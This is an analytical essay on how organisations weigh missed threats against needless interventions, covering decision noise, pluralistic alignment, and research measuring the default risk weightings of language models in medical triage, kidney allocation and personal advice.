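Economists face a similar problem when doctors make different decisions about similar patients. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) shows that researchers can partly separate radiologists' preferences from their skill if patients reach them roughly at random. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives conditions under which researchers can detect systematic mistakes in decisions such as medical diagnosis and pretrial release. A large security team might meet the requirement for roughly random assignment if a rota determined which analyst received each alert.

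Mistakes can even reveal what people value. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could try for either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away, whichever reward she would prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which shows her preference.

If an assumption is wrong, however, the inferred preferences may be wrong too. Suppose the hospital's staff lock accounts whenever the true probability of a takeover is above 1/11. A system that assumes they judge probabilities correctly will infer a ratio of ten to one. But the staff would make the same decisions if they habitually thought takeovers were twice as likely as they are. They would then be locking accounts when they believed the probability was above 2/11, and their ratio would be only 4.5 to one.

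Researchers disagree about how serious such errors usually are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very slightly wrong model of how people act on their preferences can produce very large errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more optimistic results from simulations of biased people, where small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the result when certain conditions were likely to hold. Both findings can be right, because large errors that are possible in general may not occur in favourable conditions. A hospital will have trouble telling which finding applies to it, because a system can predict the staff's decisions perfectly and still be wrong about their values. A sensible precaution is to show the staff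 the inferred ratio and some of its consequences, and ask whether they agree with it.

The assumptions can also contain value judgements. An engineer who programs a system to treat a year's delay as neglect has decided for the firm that the firm ought to care about the server. A system may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. Similarly, if tired staff accept whatever a patching tool recommends, the tool could infer that its default weighting matches their priorities.

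### When stakeholders disagree

The original assistance game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of groups with competing aims to later work, such as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Risk decisions nearly always affect several people, and the obvious way to handle their disagreements is to average their preferences. At the hospital, the security team wants a ratio of ten to one and the ward wants one to one, so the result depends on what the system averages.

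| What the system averages | Resulting threshold | Account at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two ratios, 10 and 1 | 0.15 | Lock |
| The two thresholds, 0.09 and 0.5 | 0.30 | Leave open |

Both methods sound fair, and neither group's priorities show which one to use. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the security team knows that the system averages ratios, it can report 19 instead of 10, so that the average with the ward's 1 is 10, the ratio it wanted.

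Pooling comparisons also hides disagreement. Suppose six of ten staff always prefer to patch at once and four always prefer to wait. Their pooled choices look the same as those of one person who wavers but slightly favours patching. The system would learn a mild preference that nobody holds, and the scores would not show that the four who wanted to wait were all nurses whose patients depend on the machines. *Whose Alignment* (2026) warns that language models trained on pooled feedback may acquire one consensus set of values in this way, instead of supporting organisations that differ.

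Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to build models that can represent different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. An Overton pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers, so it would show the hospital that the security team's priorities favour locking the account and the ward's favour leaving it open. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective its user specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 60% of staff would lock the account, it would recommend locking it about 60% of the time.

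Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to decide about one account, because the clinician's access would depend on chance. Overton pluralism suits people who want an accountable person to decide, because it shows her the disagreement. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a suggestion that ordinary training already partly achieves this, since long answers often include a few perspectives. Developers have also designed systems for this purpose. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier one, Modular Pluralism, that combines a general model with models of particular communities and uses another to summarise their views. The paper's own method trains a single small model to give several perspectives. With either method, somebody has to decide which perspectives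 are reasonable enough to include.

*Whose Alignment* considers steering the best fit for organisations because each has its own policies. A hospital and a design studio could each enter their own cost ratio. But a model that changes its answer when told that it is advising a hospital may only be imitating how hospitals sound. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that such a change does not show that the model faithfully represents the intended perspective. *Whose Alignment* found a case of this problem, in which models gave similarly accurate answers but differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A hospital would therefore need to test how the model weighs considerations as well as whether its answers look right.

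Steering also doesn't settle whose ratio to enter. The hospital could use the security team's ratio for office accounts and the ward's ratio for clinicians in mid-shift, and both groups might prefer this to a single average for everyone. To agree on this, they would have to discuss why they disagree, and someone would have to invite patients to that discussion.

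## The view that consistent machines improve on human judges

Until the hospital holds that discussion, each analyst will keep weighing missed break-ins against needless lockouts in their own way. One locks every doubtful account because a break-in last year nearly ended her career. Another, at the end of a night shift, leaves most of them open because every lockout means a phone call. People who favour consistent machines think it is unfair to compare AI with an ideal decision-maker when the real alternative is these two analysts. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that public officials should decide case by case whether "human algorithms or digital ones" will work better, by checking whether a digital system would improve on current practice.

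The security specialist Bruce Schneier made a related argument in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, published on Schneier on Security in 2008. He wrote that human brains suit the risks of small family groups in prehistoric East Africa, so people misjudge rare events and respond to stories more than to data. At work they also consider their department's budget and their own careers. He proposed formalising risk management, as insurers and trading firms try to do, but conceded that security often lacked the data to do this well. Companies did not know how well their defences would keep intruders out or what a break-in would cost, so they had no sound figures for p or C_FN in the threshold formula. Schneier thought they should try anyway. Forecasts such as EPSS have since supplied part of the figure for p.

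### Statistical formulas against experts

The evidence for this view goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In the magazine article *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues count several hundred such comparisons over 60 years, on questions such as how long cancer patients would live. Algorithms were more accurate in about half and roughly tied with the experts in the others. Kahneman and colleagues treat the ties as wins for algorithms too, because algorithms cost less.

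Proponents of this view think the main advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. The formula can be simple. To predict loan defaults, someone can pick six to eight obviously relevant facts, such as assets and debts, and weight them equally. In many settings this is about as accurate as a model fitted to thousands of past loans.

A more recent example concerns American judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave an algorithm the same information as the judges. They estimated that following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are estimates because nobody can observe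 what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. One reason for these releases was that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated dangerous people as safe if the latest offence was minor. Sunstein adds that algorithms usually beat people by a modest margin and cannot foresee what will happen in an individual case.

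All these studies measured how well people and formulas predicted outcomes. They did not test anyone's view of how many needless months in jail are worth one prevented crime. The bail algorithm leaves that choice open, since one county could use its forecasts to reduce crime and another could use the same forecasts to jail fewer people. The research therefore supports using machines to estimate risks much more strongly than it supports using them to set priorities. Giving equal weight to assets and debts can produce a good forecast, but that does not justify giving equal weight to a missed takeover and a needless lockout, which is a judgment that the two errors are equally bad.

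Sunstein and Reisch (*In Praise of Computation*, 2025) nevertheless think the findings have broad implications for risk assessment in health, safety and the environment. They are probably right about the part of a risk assessment that consists of forecasts.

### The audit of insurance underwriters

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical. Their interest began at an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums for large risks, such as fraud at a bank. Each request went to whichever underwriter was free, so it was a matter of chance who set a customer's price.

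The company's executives wrote five realistic cases for the underwriters and five for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about disagreement. Kahneman says 50 people read a case, in an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The researchers took pairs of employees who had assessed the same case and expressed the difference between their figures as a percentage of the average.

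The median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters. At 55%, if one underwriter asks for $9,500, another asks for about $16,700. Most of the executives had guessed 10% or less, and the median guess of 828 senior executives elsewhere was 10%. One executive thought the disagreement among underwriters cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The company's underwriters and adjusters evidently still relied a good deal on hunches, although Schneier had named insurers among the firms that replace hunches with mathematics.

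The 2016 article reports audits at two financial firms, with average differences of 48% and 60%. Experience hardly reduced these differences, which were 46% and 62% among staff with at least five years in the job.

An audit like this is easy to run because nobody needs to know the right premium. If two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy, at least one of them is wrong. But the audit doesn't measure whether the average quote is right, so a company whose underwriters all charged half the proper price would get a perfect result.

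### Analysts who disagree about the same flaw

Security analysts disagree too. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used the CVSS severity score at work to rate four flaws each. One flaw lets an attacker store malicious code in a web page, so that it runs whenever somebody visits. Officially, this attack requires action by a user, because the victim has to visit the page, and 58% of participants gave that answer. Participants also rated whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. On every flaw where the researchers examined this metric, about 60% said no and 40% yes.

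Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating, for example from "medium" to "high". Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of the repeated ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, though people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate. The researchers had chosen metrics and flaws that experts found troublesome, so these figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. But in an earlier study that drew most of its flaws at random, Holm and Afridi found that 38% of ratings under an older version of CVSS differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database.

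Under the CVSS specification, the score should not depend on who assigns it or where they work, so by that standard the disagreement is noise. Most of it concerns facts about the flaw, though at least one participant was also expressing an opinion about how much the flaw mattered. To force the score down to "low", they entered a false value for how an attacker reaches the flaw.

### Ten analysts against one machine

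Replacing inconsistent people with a consistent machine removes the variation in their judgments, but the machine may apply the wrong cost ratio to every case. A small example shows when each problem does more harm.

Suppose a company has decided, after careful thought, that a missed takeover is four times as bad as a needless lockout. It should then lock an account when the probability of a takeover is above 1/5, or 0.20. It has 1,000 sign-ins to judge, with accurate takeover probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it divides them at random among ten analysts. The analysts' thresholds run from 0.11 to 0.29 in steps of 0.02, so they average 0.20, although no analyst uses that threshold.

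A machine with a threshold of 0.30 would leave open the 100 accounts between 0.20 and 0.30, which it should have locked. If a needless lockout counts as 1 unit of harm, an account at 0.30 has an expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 if left open and 0.7 if locked, so the mistake adds 0.5. At 0.20 the two losses are equal and the mistake adds nothing. The average mistake therefore adds 0.25, and 100 mistakes add 25 units.

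| Who decides | Threshold | Extra harm per 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts | 0.11 to 0.29 | 8 |
| A machine that is slightly wrong | 0.25 | 6 |
| A machine that is further off | 0.30 | 25 |
| A machine that treats both errors as equally bad | 0.50 | 225 |

Doubling the error in the threshold quadruples the harm it adds, because it doubles both the number of mistakes and the average harm of each one. In this example, the machine does better than the analysts if its cost ratio is between about 2.9 and 6. Even a perfect threshold would leave about 400 units of expected harm, because nobody knows for certain which accounts an intruder has. The analysts' scatter adds only 2% to that, while the equal weighting that standard learning methods use by default adds 56%.

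The machine looks much better if it learns its threshold from the analysts. Suppose last year's break-in made all ten too strict by 0.05, lowering their average threshold to 0.15. They now add about 14 units of harm, 8 from scatter and 6 from the error they share. A machine that applied their average threshold to every account would add only the 6 from the shared error. Under these assumptions, a company never increases harm by replacing its staff's varying thresholds with their average, but it might if it buys a machine with a threshold that somebody else chose.

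American criminal sentencing went through a similar change without machines. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and all chose prison in only three. Congress then created a commission to write binding guidelines. According to one study, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% to 11%. The commission had based its guidelines on average past sentences. Stephen Breyer, who helped write them, later explained that its members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved. Judges therefore became more consistent even though the commission had not settled how severe sentences should be. Many people, including judges, thought some of the new sentences were too harsh, but every judge now had to impose them. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the gap between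 harsh and average judges doubled.

The machine in the example also gives the same answer every time, which language models may not do. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, summarises a study in which ChatGPT and other language models assessed the risks of products. Safety experts judged the guidance inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer should check. A model whose thresholds averaged 0.30 and varied as much as the analysts' would add 33 units of harm, 25 from the wrong average and 8 from the variation.

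### When disagreement is not a mistake

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. If two doctors diagnose different diseases in the same patient, at least one is wrong. The underwriters all worked for one company, which wanted a single price for each policy. *Noise* therefore describes noise as a problem for organisations rather than markets, where people can have good reasons to value the same thing differently.

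Suppose the ten analysts work for ten different organisations, and each one's threshold is exactly right for her employer. The analyst with a threshold of 0.11 protects a payroll firm, while the one at 0.29 serves a clinic whose staff need their accounts quickly. An audit would find the same scatter as before, although no analyst is making a mistake. A machine with the average threshold of 0.20 improved on the analysts when they were erratic colleagues, but replacing them with it in all ten organisations would add about 10 units of harm per 1,000 accounts, if each organisation counts a needless lockout as 1 unit.

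Auditors therefore need to establish what each person was trying to achieve before they treat variation as error, even within a single organisation. A machine set somewhere between the thresholds of the hospital's security team and its ward would make decisions uniform, but neither group would have agreed to the new threshold. Many risk decisions involve several dimensions and depend on negotiation. Kahneman and colleagues accept that algorithms are less likely to be useful for decisions with either feature.

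### One set of weights in many organisations

The problem grows if the studio, the school and the hospital all take advice from the same model without stating their priorities. Bier and colleagues cite a paper by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell on AI recommendations that do not match the decision-makers' risk attitudes. With a shared model, the mismatch would affect every customer whose priorities differ from the model's default.

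Sharing a model also makes organisations more likely to fail together. Suppose ten hospitals choose their thresholds independently, and each has a one in ten chance of choosing a dangerously high one. On average one hospital will be badly protected, and the chance that all ten will be is one in ten billion. If they all use one model, and it has a one in ten chance of setting the threshold dangerously high, the average is still one hospital, but the chance that all ten will be badly protected is one in ten. This hardly matters for a design studio, whose customers can go elsewhere for a week, but hospitals take one another's patients when something goes wrong and cannot do so if they are all in trouble. An attacker who discovers what the model ignores can also use the same method against every hospital.

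When UK transplant centres made their own choices about donated livers, a patient who did badly under one centre's approach might have done better under another's. The national score's five-year horizon, however, put younger patients at a disadvantage across the country. Independent choices also let organisations learn from one another. If nine hospitals lock accounts at a threshold of 0.10 and another uses 0.40, they can compare results after a year, which they could not do if all ten used the same threshold.

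Sharing a model also has advantages. One expert team can examine it for hundreds of small clinics that could not afford to do so themselves, and a correction can reach all of them in a day. The clinics can keep most of this benefit if they share the model's probabilities but each enter their own cost ratio.

### Measuring and changing the weights

Defenders of consistent machines reasonably argue that even if a machine's weights are wrong, they are easier to find and correct than a person's. The hospital could run last year's 10,000 sign-ins through a model overnight and see where it switches from leaving accounts open to locking them. It could then repeat the test with only the account holder's job changed. An analyst could not work through so many cases, and she would probably notice what the test was about. Researchers have begun to measure the weights of language models in this way, as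 the next section describes.

The bail study shows that algorithms can also help measure how much weight people give to different factors. Sunstein says that without the algorithm as a comparison, nobody would have known how much judges overweight the current charge. A related study found that judges also respond to defendants' mugshots and more readily release people who look well groomed, which judges probably wouldn't report about themselves. Once a county has the forecasts, it can choose how much crime to accept in return for fewer people in jail, and it can change that choice later.

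People can also change their weights, as the sentencing guidelines showed. A hospital that has settled on a ratio can give its analysts a written threshold, which will make them more consistent without new software, though they may become less consistent again when they are tired. To that extent, the research on noise supports explicit rules, which SSVC already provides for patching. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepts Sunstein's theory that algorithms can remove bias and noise, but argues that people will misuse them unless they consider empirical and technical limits.

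The reply also depends on someone doing the measuring, which took years for the liver score, even though a formula is far easier to inspect than a language model. Kahneman and colleagues say that managers should monitor algorithms, adjust them as cases change and keep the authority to overrule them.

How easily an organisation can change the weights depends on the kind of machine. An administrator can edit a sign-in tool's threshold in a minute, but a language model has no such setting. The hospital would have to state its ratio in the instructions, rerun old cases to check that the advice shifts by the right amount, and repeat the test whenever the vendor releases a new version.

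## What values language models apply when none are stated

Few people who ask a language model for advice will state the values it should apply. Someone who wakes with a tight chest may ask whether to go to hospital without saying how many unnecessary trips they would accept to avoid missing one heart attack. The model's answer still depends on some weighting of unnecessary trips against missed heart attacks, which nobody chose for this patient. Researchers have begun to measure these default weightings, often using medical cases because doctors can say which patients needed urgent care.

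### Recovering a cost ratio from medical advice

The main study is *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, which a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University released in July 2026. One of its patients is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning, without pain, and now feels fine. The researchers gave a model his description and asked for the probability that he needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked whether he should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Neither request mentioned the downsides of going or of staying home.

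The probability at which a model's advice switches from "no" to "yes" gives its cost ratio, as it did for the hospital's security staff. Models do not switch at one exact probability, so the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of a "yes" rises with the model's stated probability, and read the break-even point from it. This single ratio, combined with the model's own probabilities, generally reproduced 80–100% of its decisions.

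The team tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. It ran each model at three levels of reasoning (how much the model works through a problem before answering), for a total of 18 configurations.

The patient cases came from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, that Ramaswamy and colleagues had published in *Nature Medicine* earlier in 2026. Doctors wrote the cases, and each appears in 16 versions. The versions differ in the patient's race and sex, in whether the text contains a cue that might sway the answer, and in whether the patient has trouble getting care.

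The main analysis uses 576 cases, of which the doctors judged 64 to be clear emergencies and 512 not to be emergencies. It leaves out 384 cases in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed prompt attention but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. A larger set of 1,248 cases includes these as emergencies and adds 288 textbook cases, for a total of 640 emergencies. Each story has 16 versions, so the 64 emergencies in the main analysis would come from only four stories, and its percentages might have been quite different if the doctors had written four others.

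### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

ChatGPT Health caught only about 48% of the 64 emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two, and gave the same advice to patients close to respiratory failure. It also sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. When the Microsoft team gave these cases to models from the other families shown in its main comparison, without stating a priority, they caught 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. In numbers of cases, that comes to roughly:

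| | Emergencies missed, of 64 | Needless referrals, of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 | 51 |
| Other model families | 0 to 4 | 61 to 143 |

Which row is better depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Even compared with a model that has the worst figures in both columns of the second row, ChatGPT Health misses 29 more emergencies and avoids 92 needless visits. It would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is less than about three times as bad as a needless visit, and hardly anyone thinks that. But one case in nine was an emergency in this test. If only one in 100 people who consult a chatbot has an emergency, the same error rates raise that threshold to about 39 times as bad. Most patients would probably still choose the other models, but a health service with overflowing emergency departments could at least make a case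 for ChatGPT Health.

The researchers doubted that ChatGPT Health lacked medical knowledge, because the models they tested were very good at ranking patients. Given a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, all 18 configurations gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time on the smaller set, and 86–94% of the time on the larger one, which includes the cases that divided the doctors. Guessing would be right half the time. A model that ranks patients this well can catch nearly all the emergencies if it refers people at a low enough probability. The researchers therefore attribute most of the difference in performance to the models' default weightings.

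### How a default can favour safety and still miss emergencies

ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, one of the models in the study. Yet the default ratios recovered from the 18 configurations ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety.

The recovered ratio and the verdict on ChatGPT Health differ partly because the ratio compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities, while the verdict compares the service's decisions with the doctors' judgements. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to a group of patients, half of whom need emergency care, and refers anyone it rates above 0.10 to hospital. Its recovered ratio is nine to one in favour of safety, but it refers nobody in this group. A doctor who knew that half of them needed emergency care and referred none would have a ratio below one to one. For most of the models in the study, the share of patients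 who needed emergency care did not match the probability the model had stated.

The Microsoft team could not reproduce the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, because it is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions and safeguards it built around GPT-5-mini. The team describes its work as an analysis of implicit priorities rather than an audit of the product. ChatGPT Health could also recommend a doctor's appointment within a day or two, whereas the models had to answer yes or no to the emergency department, which may have led them to answer "yes" in some doubtful cases.

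Even a strong preference for avoiding needless visits would not fully explain the service's results. A threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities that gives a 10% false-alarm rate catches more than 48% of the emergencies. The service therefore found fewer emergencies than its underlying model's estimates would have allowed, and no single cost ratio could produce that result. The researchers suggest that the service may not have applied one consistent ratio. The unexplained gap was much smaller on the larger set of cases.

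### What happens when somebody states a ratio

The researchers then repeated the yes-or-no question, adding a ratio for weighing missed emergencies against needless visits. They used seven ratios, from 1:100, at which a needless visit counts a hundred times as much as a missed emergency, to 100:1, at which the weights are reversed. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would refer patients only when the probability of an emergency was above 0.99 at 1:100, and whenever it was above 0.01 at 100:1.

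With ratios of five or ten to one, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more emergencies on the smaller set, with no increase in needless referrals, and roughly 30% more on the larger set, with slightly more needless referrals. A lower threshold normally produces more needless referrals, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions follow its own probabilities more closely.

| Configuration | Response to a stated ratio |
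|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Hardly moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved the right way but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

The configurations that hardly responded to the instructions had fairly low thresholds, so they kept sending people to hospital even when the stated ratio meant they should avoid needless visits. Giving the models a threshold, such as 0.09, instead of a ratio led to similar results.

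Another option for a hospital whose model responds too weakly is to collect a modest number of local cases that its doctors have reviewed, decide how much worse a missed emergency is, and find the threshold on the model's probabilities that minimizes total harm. Software outside the model then applies that threshold to new patients. This works even if the probabilities are systematically too high or too low, as long as the model still ranks patients well and the error doesn't drift over time. It is a strong demonstration of how machines can estimate while humans set priorities, although it used only written cases.

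The instructions in the experiment were also more technical than a worried parent would write. The researchers listed a cost for each error, told the model that it had training in decision analysis and asked it to minimise the expected cost. An organisation can add such instructions to the start of every conversation. For people who state no priority, the researchers recommend that a system should ask for one or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. That default would still be a value judgement, and a crowded hospital might object to it, but the hospital would know what the default was.

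### When one ratio does not describe the model

The method comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tried it on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The study used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. A model could say that the patient had the condition, say that the patient did not, or defer the decision, so the researchers inferred a penalty for deferring as well as for each kind of error.

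The recovered costs predicted 61–82% of decisions, depending on the model. This is well above chance, but the supposed priorities leave 18–39% of decisions unexplained. Some of the correct predictions were also easy, because in some settings the models almost always deferred.

When the researchers asked models how heavily they would weigh a missed illness against a false alarm, the answers usually gave the missed illness more weight than the models' decisions implied. A model's answer for a task in general predicted only 24–58% of its choices, and asking again about a specific patient made little difference. A hospital that wants to know how a model weighs the two errors should therefore test it on cases rather than rely on its answers.

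The most awkward result for the method is that the priorities it finds may depend on whether the request for a decision mentions a probability. The researchers added to the request the probability that a model had given for the same patient in a separate conversation. This gave the model no new information about the patient, but it deferred much less often and its recovered costs changed substantially. Its decisions also became more consistent, with the recovered costs now predicting 85–100% of them.

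Stating costs in the request usually moved the recovered ratio in the right direction, but in some settings the ratio overshot the target, and in a minority it moved the wrong way. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning came close to the target more often than the others. The triage study, which used newer models, found that stated costs controlled the ratio better.

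Yamin and colleagues' method can be useful without a perfect fit, much as an economist can predict how shoppers will respond to a price rise even though shoppers are not fully consistent. Random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the median recovered cost ratios by at most 2.5%, so the results don't depend on models reporting their beliefs exactly. The recovered ratios also helped predict how much a model would improve when someone stated a cost ratio.

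### Whether caution carries over from one task to another

A cost ratio measured on emergency patients is weak evidence of how a model would make decisions about a drone or a pension. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people more broadly, using three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and choosing investments in an unsteady market. Participants received information gradually. Each rated how risky the situation was, then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold.

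For each participant, the researchers fitted a curve relating perceived risk to the boldness of the action taken, and used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude. Two participants who rate the same patient as equally ill but assign different urgency levels have different risk attitudes in this sense.

Most models were consistent within a task. The researchers gave each model the same situation 30 times, clearing its memory in between. When its risk ratings were similar, Grok 4 made its most common choice about 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so nearly 100% of the time. Qwen3-Max made consistent decisions, but its risk ratings for the same drone flight varied widely.

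Across tasks, five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest of all with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues treat this as a domain-specific anomaly in a general pattern, but with only six models, an exception that large deserves more weight than they give it. A buyer who had tested Grok 4 only on drones would have wrongly expected its medical advice to be bold. Even among the other five, how sharply a model's decisions responded to rising risk in one task did not predict how sharply they would respond in another.

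The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than those of the 100 people. This is consistent with the triage study, which found that defaults varied substantially between models but did not compare them with people. Models could differ a good deal from one another and still differ less than people do.

These attitudes are not cost ratios. The participants rated the safety of the drone's surroundings or the severity of the patient's condition, and their ratings may already reflect how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The participants could therefore have made some of the value judgement when they gave their ratings, before the researchers began to measure it.

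### Kidneys, ties and coin flips

Emergency triage involves a trade-off between two errors that everyone agrees are bad. Choosing which of two patients gets a kidney raises harder questions, because people disagree about what should count. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same simplified choices that earlier researchers had given to people. The patients could differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these factors. In the other five, different factors favored different patients. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

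When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, choosing younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents, while most people chose the one with more. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too.

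A second experiment tested how the models ranked different considerations. The researchers combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits and two states of health into eight types of patient, and had the models choose between the patients in every pair. The 289 people in the original study generally put age ahead of drinking, but they made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Some made no exceptions. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

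An absolute rule favoring the younger patient gives age infinite weight relative to health, so no improvement in the older patient's health could make up for the difference in age. A doctor or an ethics committee might defend such a rule after debate, but probably nobody at DeepSeek chose this one.

Answers from different people also varied much more than repeated answers from one model. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This comparison can mislead, because sixty answers from one model are more like sixty answers from one person than one answer each from sixty people, and one person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that in practice a single model may advise everyone who asks. The same kinds of patient would then lose every time, as with the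 national liver score.

A further experiment tested hesitation directly by adding a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often among the models, fell well short of the human rate. To check whether the wording explained this, the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose the third option.

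This contrasts with the diagnosis tasks, in which some models deferred almost every time. Training texts may explain the difference. They must contain many examples of doctors passing a difficult diagnosis to someone else, which is ordinary medical caution, but far fewer of people admitting that neither patient has the better claim to a kidney and flipping a coin. Whatever the cause, a model that defers readily on factual questions may not do so on moral ones. A hospital that expects its software to refer difficult value judgements to a person will have to test for that separately.

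Training can change some of this. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. When the models had to choose between two patients, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices did about as well as the best of the models. When the trained models could also flip a coin, they began to do so, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where people had hesitated.

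The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may weigh the patients differently. The scenarios also leave out tissue matching, waiting lists and the other factors that decide who gets a kidney in practice. The results concern the values behind a choice and do not show how well a model would run a transplant service.

### Advice on work, friends and family

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. For a person deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, for example, it named fulfilment for moving and stability for staying. Two of the researchers accepted 92% of its labels in a sample of 800. The team then sorted the 2,288 different labels into four broad groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact,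 security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose one of two options in every dilemma, without explaining the choice. The researchers calculated how often each model chose one group of values over another. Benevolence and connection had the lowest average rate in all three models, below exploration and growth by 12.5 percentage points in GPT-4o, 15.9 in DeepSeek and 19.9 in Gemini. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so a preference for the first option does not explain the pattern.

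All three models favoured security somewhat more often, and growth somewhat less often, in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum. The researchers worry that if millions of people take advice from models with similar leanings, those people may gradually come to put self-development ahead of their relationships.

The study does not make the comparison needed to support that worry. It has no record of what friends or counsellors would have advised, or of what the posters later wished they had done. People may be more likely to ask strangers about a friendship that has already gone bad, and then even someone who values connection highly could have good reason to advise leaving. A winning rate below 50% therefore shows which options the models chose less often, not whether they gave connection too little weight. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a single option can serve several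 values. Someone who moves to a city for a better job may be doing it to support their parents.

### Whether a pattern of choice is a value

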